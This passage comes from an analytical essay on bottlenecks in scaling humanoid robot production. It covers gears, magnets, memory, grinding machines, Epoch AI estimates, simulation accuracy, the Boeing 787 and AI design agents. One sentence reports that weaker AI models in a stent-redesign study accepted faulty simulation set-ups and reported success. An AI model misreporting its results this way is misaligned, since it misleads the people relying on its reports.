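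Capable AI would give robot makers a reason to promise large orders. But if it also helped them redesign their joints every few months, a supplier might hesitate to buy tooling that could soon be useless. A robot maker could solve this by paying for the tooling itself, or by keeping the gears the same while redesigning the parts around them.

Some spare capacity already exists. An article on the Chinese finance site 中财网 reports that Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker of strain wave gears, sold 425,000 of them in 2025 while using 68 per cent of its capacity. It could therefore have made roughly 200,000 more. At 12 gears per robot, that would be enough for nearly 17,000 humanoids, about as many as the world built that year.

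### Magnets and memory chips

Some delays come from trade policy rather than physics or demand. In 2025, China began to require export licences for some of the rare-earth materials and magnets that compact electric motors need. China makes most of the world's magnets and, by McKinsey's estimate, mines 69 per cent of the world's rare earths. Elon Musk said that magnet supply had affected production of Optimus.

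A factory can finish a magnet on time and still have to wait for export approval. Paying more or running the factory better may not shorten that wait. Engineers could design a motor with weaker magnets, but it would have to be larger or heavier to produce the same torque. Tesla was still changing the design of Optimus's hand more than a year after the export controls began, so magnets probably explain little of the robot's total delay.

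The memory shortage of 2026 is closer to an ordinary response to demand. Chipmakers have switched production to the high-bandwidth memory that AI data centres use, so they make less of other kinds. *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026) reports that the price of 16 gigabytes of computer memory in Hong Kong rose from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500. Samsung's chief financial officer expects the shortage to deepen in 2027 and supply to stay tight through 2028.

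Robots need this memory too, and the memory maker Micron expects each one to use 200 gigabytes or more by 2030, according to TechRadar's *'Robots could need 200GB+ of DRAM'*. At the Hong Kong shop price, 200 gigabytes would cost about $2,400, up from roughly $500 to $600. A humanoid's parts cost between $30,000 and $150,000, so the memory would make up 2 to 8 per cent of that cost. A company that wants robots badly would pay that, and could outbid a phone maker for the chips. Micron benefits if investors believe robots will need a lot of memory, so its 200-gigabyte estimate may be too high.

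Robot makers seem to be short of something. In *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook* (Chiang, 2026), the Japanese robot maker Fanuc reported record quarterly orders, up 37 per cent, while rising costs and supply bottlenecks weighed on its profits. The Japan Robot Association's *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026) shows that its members received orders for 67,003 industrial robots between July and September and built 51,414, which added about four weeks of production to their backlog.

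The memory shortage could be one cause of this gap, but a surge in orders alone would also produce it. Output still rose 8 per cent from the year before, and humanoid makers kept growing even faster. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, counts more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than Denain and Rivière estimated for all of 2025. The memory shortage has therefore not stopped robot production from growing, though it may have delayed some robots or made them more expensive.

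### How many robots factories could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, tried to estimate how fast robot production could grow if demand suddenly became almost unlimited. They assume that a large advance in robots' abilities causes this surge in demand at the end of 2027, and ask how many robots a year factories could be making three years later.

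| Robots | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable rate, end of 2030 | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |

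They reach these figures in two ways. One looks at how much production of other goods sped up when demand rose suddenly. Each growth figure below is a year's output divided by the previous year's.

| Product | Growth before | Growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
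| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use the range from 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out rubber and drones. They assume that humanoid production will be about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. If a surge in demand multiplies yearly growth by m, the rate three years later is

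200,000 × (2.52 × m)³.

This gives about 9 million humanoids a year if m is 1.4 and about 34 million if m is 2.2. Denain and Rivière's range is roughly 10 to 30 million.

The other method, counting factories and parts, gives lower numbers. The estimate of 6 to 9 months for a new Chinese factory assumes unlimited funding, and 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from the start of construction to trial production in eight months. Western companies can avoid the usual wait of two years or more by converting a car plant, which takes 6 to 10 months. Humanoid makers would therefore spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving only about two years of fast growth.

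To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run them. This estimate assumes that Agility Robotics' factory will reach 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 robots a year, up from the 150 to 500 it makes now. The assumed output is plausible for a mature factory, because car factories already produce about as many vehicles per square foot.

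Precision planetary and cycloidal reducers would run out first. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal ones, so the supply of either type would limit output to 500,000 robots a year. The supply of strain wave gears would allow 1 million robots, torque sensors and precise encoders would each allow 1.25 million, and planetary roller screws would allow 1.5 million. These limits would apply only if all of the parts went to humanoids, so the real ones are lower. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

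### How reliable the Epoch estimates are

The estimate for strain wave gears may be too high. Denain and Rivière assume that factories make about 12 million a year. After the 2022 expansion, Harmonic Drive's Japanese plants were meant to make 2.6 million, and Leaderdrive's capacity is about 0.6 million. The Body Problem's *Sinew*, an essay on robot supply chains, puts the Harmonic Drive group's share of the world market at about 85 per cent. If that is roughly right, the world total is much closer to 3 or 4 million than to 12, which would limit humanoid production to about 300,000 a year. But estimates of market share vary a lot, and some count only the most precise gears.

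Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to rise at least fourfold by 2030, which requires growth of about 32 per cent a year from 2025. Harmonic Drive has approached or exceeded that rate only while expanding to meet a boom, but Leaderdrive's sales have grown about 42 per cent a year over three years. Denain and Rivière's more ambitious case requires a 10- to 30-fold increase, or growth of 58 to 97 per cent a year for five years. Leaderdrive grew 73 per cent in 2025, but partly by using machines it already owned.

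The humanoid forecast looks cautious in another respect. If production were 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and kept doubling every nine months, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030 without any surge in demand. So the rate that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable is no faster than the trend they already assume. The trend has held so far. Output reached 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so it was still doubling roughly every six months, if the two counts define humanoids in the same way.

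Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots. Their estimates are therefore a baseline that AI would have to improve on, and don't contradict forecasts in which superintelligence speeds everything up. Kokotajlo's guess of a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence is at least 100 times the 5 to 10 million that they consider plausible after three years.

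Better management could plausibly close some of that gap. A Western factory takes more than twice as long to build as a Chinese one of the same kind, and the time concrete takes to set can't explain the difference. But even the factory built in eight months in Shanghai was a car factory, using machines that suppliers already knew how to make.

### Grinding machines

The shortage of gears and screws may result from a shortage of the machines that make them. Manufacturers give many of these parts their final shape with grinding machines, in which a spinning abrasive wheel removes a thin layer of hardened metal. If the builders of grinding machines had long order backlogs, gear and screw makers could not expand quickly, however much money they had.

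The number of machines needed is

M = N × s × t / h,

where N is the number of robots a year, s is the number of screws in each, t is the grinding time per screw and h is the hours a machine runs in a year. As an illustration, suppose a million humanoids need ten roller screws each, every screw takes two hours to grind, and a machine runs for 6,000 hours a year. Manufacturers would need about 3,300 machines. At half an hour per screw, they would need about 830.

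If each machine costs $1 million, that is $0.8 billion to $3.3 billion of equipment. *Sinew* estimates that American factories make about $1.1 billion of precision grinding machines of all types a year. The higher figure would therefore be three years of American output, and few of those machines are likely to be suited to screw threads. Germany, Japan and Taiwan also supply grinding machines, so a million humanoids a year looks feasible within a few years. Making 100 million a year would require the machine builders to expand enormously first.

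Grinding seems less likely to limit production of strain wave gears. Harmonic Drive ordered and installed enough equipment for a large expansion in 17 months, during a worldwide shortage of parts. Its main purchases that year were machine tools, inspection equipment, cutting tools and fixtures, so grinding machines were at most one item among several. The expansion was also cheap, at about $83 per gear of planned extra annual capacity. At 12 gears per robot, equipment to supply a million humanoids a year would cost about $1 billion.

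McKinsey attributes gear makers' slow expansion to machining, the need for precise measuring equipment, and the long time customers take to test and approve a new production line. Torque sensor production is limited by calibration, which suppliers have barely automated. AI might speed up the measuring and calibration, but a customer that wants proof of durability still has to run the gears for thousands of hours.

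Manufacturers can also avoid some grinding. *Sinew* notes that hard turning, which uses a very hard cutting tool to shape metal after it has been hardened, is replacing grinding in some uses. Leaderdrive is developing planetary roller screws with a process that its supporters say is faster than the conventional one, although one part in five still fails inspection.

### Parts for prototypes and parts for mass production

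A component shortage that stops a company from making a million robots may hardly affect its ability to develop a better robot. Suppose a team builds 50 prototypes in each of six cycles, which is a high estimate. Those 300 robots would need 3,600 strain wave gears, about three days of Leaderdrive's output in 2025. Grinding ten roller screws for each robot, at two hours a screw, would take one machine a year.

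| | 300 prototypes | A million robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Strain wave gears | 3,600 | 12 million |
| Roller screws | 3,000 | 10 million |
| Grinding machines for the screws | 1 | 3,300 |
| 200 gigabytes of memory each, at shop prices | $0.7 million | $2.4 billion |

Small buyers can still be stuck in the same queue as large ones. If a team in the earlier 16-week example had waited 60 weeks for a microcontroller instead of 8 weeks for its parts, the cycle would have taken 68 weeks. But the team could have paid more to avoid the wait. For 100 chips that normally cost $5 each, paying ten times the price would have cost an extra $4,500, less than one day's pay for the team's ten engineers.

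If nobody had the chip in stock, the team could have redesigned the board around a different one. That means drawing a new circuit, adapting the software and ordering another board, which takes three to four weeks at normal speed. Even with another four weeks of design, the prototype would have been ready many months sooner. AI can already do much of this work, so a capable AI would make a prototype less dependent on any particular chip. A company making thousands of robots a week can't switch as easily, because it has to find a large supply of the new chip and test the revised board.

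Gears are harder to replace than chips, because a different gear may need a different motor and housing. A team can protect itself from long lead times by stocking several sizes of gear and designing its joints around them, or by making its own gears, as Unitree does. Otherwise, a boom in demand for robots could slow the development of new ones, since a supplier with a year of orders for finished designs has little reason to interrupt production to make 50 experimental gears.

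## Whether prediction can replace prototypes

If a team can predict that a gear will fail, it doesn't have to order the gear, wait for it and break it. Better prediction could reduce the number of prototype cycles even if lead times stayed the same. Wiseman's argument for Inference depended on how much prediction can reduce that number.

### Easy and hard things to simulate

Engineers usually predict stress with finite element analysis, which divides a part into thousands of small pieces and calculates the forces between them. Similar methods predict how heat spreads through a motor and how magnetic fields turn its rotor. These predictions are usually good for a solid metal part, because physicists have known the equations for over a century and engineers can measure the few properties the equations require, such as stiffness.

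The motion of a rigid arm is easier still to calculate. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) used a rigid-arm model to choose motors and gearboxes. A larger motor is stronger but also makes the arm heavier to move, so the designers calculated how much spare torque each joint would have with different combinations before building any of them. The calculation replaced some prototypes, but it relied on movements from games that an earlier prototype had played against elite players.

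Friction is harder to predict because it depends on the surfaces, the lubricant, the temperature and how tightly the joint was assembled. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that static friction, the resistance a joint has to overcome before it starts to move, was about nine times as high in one legged robot's joints as in another's. Wear also changes friction over time, which most simulations neglect, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025).

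Contact between hard parts is difficult because tiny errors in position have large effects. Suppose two metal parts press together with a contact stiffness k of 10 million newtons per metre. An error x of a hundredth of a millimetre changes the force between them by

F = k × x = 10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100 newtons,

about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. *LABIT* (2026), a study of robotic assembly, found that small differences in how a robot gripped a part and where the fixture held it changed which surfaces touched first, so the real forces differed from the simulated ones.

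In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked the predictions of three robotics physics engines against motion-capture recordings of simple experiments. They ran each experiment 20 times and measured how far a typical run differed from the average. In the table, a value of 1 means that the most accurate engine was as close to the average real run as a typical real run was.

| Experiment | Error of the most accurate engine |
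|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.6 |
| Satin stretching | 0.7 |
| Plastic object falling onto a slope | 1.3 |
| Satin sagging under its own weight | 7.9 |
| Soft foam stretching, twisting, bending or shearing | 10 to 15 |
| Rubber ball bouncing | 15.6 |

Wang and colleagues gave the engines measured material properties but left the other settings at their defaults, so tuning might reduce these errors. Engineers can also use slower software that models soft materials in more detail. But the pattern suggests that a rigid forearm is easier to design by simulation than a soft fingertip that grips and slips, and robots need better hardware most in their hands.

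### How errors add up

The clearest recent measurement for a robot joint comes from Huang, Dong and Zhao's *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026). They used a computer model to choose a motor and planetary gearbox together, built the actuator, and tested it in a leg that jumps up a vertical rail.

| | Predicted | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
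| Motor torque per ampere (newton-metres) | 0.0478 | 0.0445 | 7% lower |
| Motor speed without a load (radians per second) | 899 | 790 | 12% lower |
| Mass of the actuator (kilograms) | 0.689 | 0.729 | 6% higher |
| Height of the jump (metres) | 1.008 | 0.840 | 17% lower |

When Huang and colleagues put the measured motor properties into the model, the predicted jump fell to 0.898 metres. Adding the measured mass lowered it to 0.893. They attribute the remaining 5 centimetres to effects in the gearbox, the rail and the control system that the model leaves out.

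Small prediction errors partly cancel if they are independent but add up if they are in the same direction. Suppose a robot's performance is the product of ten quantities, and each prediction is off by 2 per cent. If the errors are independent, the typical total error is about 2 × √10, or 6 per cent. If every quantity turns out worse than predicted, performance falls short by 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. The second case is common because designers are more likely to leave out friction, cables and screws than to overestimate them.

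Even so, the model correctly ranked the new actuator above a commercial one. It overestimated the jump of a leg with the commercial actuator too, predicting 0.930 metres when the leg actually jumped 0.750. It predicted that the new design would jump 8 per cent higher, and the real difference was 12 per cent. Engineers could use a model like this to reject weak designs without building them. But if a customer had needed a one-metre jump, the team would have discovered the shortfall only by building the leg, and would then have needed another prototyping cycle.

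Measurements from one prototype can improve the predictions for the next. *Geometric Workspace Analysis and Transmission-Aware Dynamics of a Serial Spherical Tool* (2026) predicted a surgical robot's joint torques to within 13 per cent after measuring the friction in each joint. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) found that the same fitted values worked for several copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal, apart from possible small differences due to wear. A team that keeps a robot's joints and changes only its limbs might therefore predict the next version's behaviour quite well. Joints with strain wave gears may be an exception, since *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025) calls actuators that contain these gears "notably hard to model".

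### Fewer wings for the Boeing 787

Aircraft makers have relied on simulation for much longer than robot makers. Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, around 1980, and 11 for the 787, according to *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, a presentation by a Boeing chief engineer (Ball, 2008). Two other sources give lower counts for the 767. Boeing (2003) put the total at "more than 50" and expected to test no more than a dozen wings for the 787, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Maps Out Wind-Tunnel Testing for 7E7* gives 50 to 60. Depending on the count, the number of wings tested fell by a factor of about five to seven.

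Boeing attributed the drop in wings tested to better airflow simulation, which let its engineers discard weak designs before anyone built a model. This saved a lot of work, since each wind-tunnel model took nearly four months to build, but it may not have saved many rounds of testing. Boeing planned to test four wings in its first round of high-speed tests, followed by two more rounds. If the 767's engineers had tested about 26 wings in each of three rounds, simulation would have reduced the number of wings tested by 66 without reducing the number of rounds.

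The 787 was still delayed. Boeing had planned its first flight for late 2007, according to *Boeing Delays Dreamliner Test—Again* (Spak, 2009), but it did not fly until 15 December 2009. The first delivery to an airline, in September 2011, was more than three years late. Spak mentions production problems, which better airflow simulation could not have prevented.

A failed prediction did cause part of the delay. In May 2009, Boeing was bending the wings of a test aircraft upwards when layers of carbon fibre separated near the join between the wings and the body. FlightGlobal reports that strain gauges, which measure how much a material stretches, gave readings that did not match the model. The first flight had been due by the end of June, but Boeing had to reinforce the join and postponed the flight by five and a half months. Aerospace Testing International reports that Boeing blamed manufacturing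 problems, while insiders blamed the design.

This failure therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the two-year delay to the first flight. Overconfidence in calculations may also have contributed to an earlier redesign of the wing box, the structure at the centre of the wings. A source told FlightGlobal that Boeing had adopted risky weight-saving ideas without enough test data or manufacturing experience.

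Boeing could check its simulations of airflow over a wing against decades of wind-tunnel tests, but the carbon-fibre join was new. The 787 is therefore good evidence that prediction can replace many tests of a familiar kind of part, but also a reason not to rely on prediction for a new kind. It doesn't show that testing fewer wings made the aircraft late, or how much longer Boeing would have taken if it had tested 77.

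### Design hours and building rounds

AI can save hours of design work, rounds of building, or both. An AI that only produces designs faster may just lengthen the queue for testing, as seems to have happened with scientists' hypotheses.

In 2025, the start-up Quilter used AI to lay out the two circuit boards of a small computer. VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer* reports that the work took 38.5 hours of human labour, compared with the 428 hours professional designers had quoted, and that the computer started on the first attempt. According to PCD&F's *Quilter AI Tool Lays Out Complete Computer Design in Less Than Week*, engineers often allow for three to five revisions of a board. At the normal speed of three to four weeks for a board with components, avoiding three revisions would save 9 to 12 weeks, about as long as 428 hours of work would take one engineer.

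But *Linux computer with 843 components designed by AI boots on first attempt*, an online discussion, quotes Quilter as saying that it kept a circuit published by the chip maker NXP and was testing only the layout. A proven circuit removes many of the mistakes that lead to revisions, so a human designer might also have produced a working board on the first attempt. The result is good evidence that Quilter's approach saves hours of work, but weak evidence that it reduces the number of prototyping rounds.

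Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, had an AI agent complete a whole prototyping round by itself. It designed a circuit that filters out mains hum, printed the board, placed the parts with a robot arm and other machines, and tested the result. The run took 2 hours and 39 minutes, from surveying the workbench to loading the next blank board after the test. Before it started, the agent rehearsed everything in a simulation of the workbench, which exposed five defects, including a test plan that would have rejected a good board. The finished board removed more hum than the agent required, but it also weakened some low frequencies it should have let through. The agent worked out why and drew a second version. Rehearsal may have prevented several failed rounds, but the agent still needed a measurement to find the problem with the low frequencies.

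Some results come from simulation alone. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that reduced the calculated strain in a metal stent by a third, using 15 simulations and $19 of AI model use. A person still had to set up the simulation, because weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success. Nobody built the redesigned stent, so we don't know whether the redesign saved a round of prototyping.

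The best evidence about prototyping rounds comes from *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked four AI agents to design robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap and a rope. The agents could use toy-style bricks, gears and motors, plus one 3D-printed part of their own design. The researchers then built the designs that passed in simulation.

The first simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen robots passed in simulation, but none crossed the real obstacles in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, frames sagged and gears came apart. One of the agents then asked for measurements, which showed, for example, that a friction pin could resist only 4.5 newton-millimetres of torque, not the assumed 24.5. The agent also compared videos of the failures with the simulation and added effects the simulator had left out, such as bricks peeling apart under load.

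With the improved simulator, 66 per cent of new designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality. The rate was 77 per cent for the easiest obstacles and 42 per cent for the hardest. On the two easier of the three obstacle levels, Nehme and colleagues gave the agents videos of each failure and let them redesign the robot once. This raised the success rate from 73 to 93 per cent, so about three quarters of these designs needed one round of building and testing, and most of the rest needed two.

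Combining abilities in one robot was harder. Each agent could design separate robots for nine or ten of the ten easiest obstacles in simulation, but none of their all-purpose robots crossed more than six of the real obstacles. The rope needed a light robot that could hang from above, while other obstacles needed extra height or reach. A humanoid has to combine far more abilities. A robot also needed to cross an obstacle only once in three tries to pass, so the experiment does not show whether AI can predict how long a robot will last.

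### Learning ten times as much from each round

Even if prediction is imperfect, AI might learn more from each prototype, perhaps ten times as much, as supposed in the defence of *The Industrial Explosion*. The reader arguing the other side thought the ratio could be far larger. Modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while people without physics or precise measurements might have needed a thousand failures first.

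Sensors partly determine how much anyone can learn from a test. If a test only shows whether a robot passes, it can at best rule out half of the possible causes of a fault. With 1,000 equally likely causes, engineers would need about ten such tests (log₂ 1,000) to find the right one, however intelligent they were. If sensors recorded enough data to tell all 1,000 causes apart, they would need only one. A tenfold reduction in the number of tests is therefore plausible where engineers now collect little data or can't interpret what they have.

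Learning more from each test reduces the number of rounds but does not shorten any of them. Suppose a project now needs eight rounds, with the first seven each revealing one fault for the team to correct and the robot passing in the eighth. At 16 weeks a round, the project takes 128 weeks. An AI that learned ten times as much from each test might identify all seven faults from the first prototype. The team would still have to build a second prototype to check the corrections, so the project would take 32 weeks, which is four times faster rather than ten. Learning a hundred times as much would not save any more time, because only a correct prediction before the first build could reduce two rounds to one.

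Some faults also stay hidden until the team corrects others, as happened with Starship's boosters. If h of the seven faults are each hidden behind the one before, the project needs h + 2 rounds. The last column uses the 5.5-week cycle from the earlier example, which assumes instant design and expedited parts.

| Hidden faults | Rounds | Time at 16 weeks a round | Time at 5.5 weeks a round |
|---|---|---|---|
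| 0 | 2 | 32 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 2 | 4 | 64 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 4 | 6 | 96 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 6 | 8 | 128 weeks | 44 weeks |

In the worst case, learning more from each round saves no time, and only shorter rounds help. Engineers can partly avoid this by testing parts separately. For example, they could run a knee on a test stand for an hour before the robot can walk, and find out in the first round whether the knee overheats.

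### Faults that nobody has modelled

A sceptic can reply that engineers cannot simulate a kind of failure they have never seen. Nobody had included peeling in the first RoboBuilder simulator, so it could not predict that bricks would peel apart. More computing power would not have corrected that error. The rope bridge is easier to simulate because engineers already know how ropes break.

But a fault that surprises one team may already be familiar to another. Flexing cables caused trouble in both Agility's and Figure's robots, so an AI that had studied failures across many companies might have warned either of them, if companies shared their records. This would help more with ordinary motors, gears and cables, which have failed in many machines before, than with a new artificial muscle.

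Well-instrumented tests can reveal a genuinely new fault before it ruins the prototype. Strain gauges on the 787 showed Boeing that its model was wrong while the damage was still repairable. Boeing had bent the same wings beyond their normal maximum load in April, about a month before it noticed the mismatch. If the April readings already differed from the model, an AI that compared every sensor reading with its predicted value might have found the problem then.

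Earlier detection has limits too. A sensor in the wrong place may miss a fault, and every added sensor and cable can itself fail or change how a small joint behaves. Some faults also cause little measurable change until late, so even a very capable AI may have to wait for the first sample to break.
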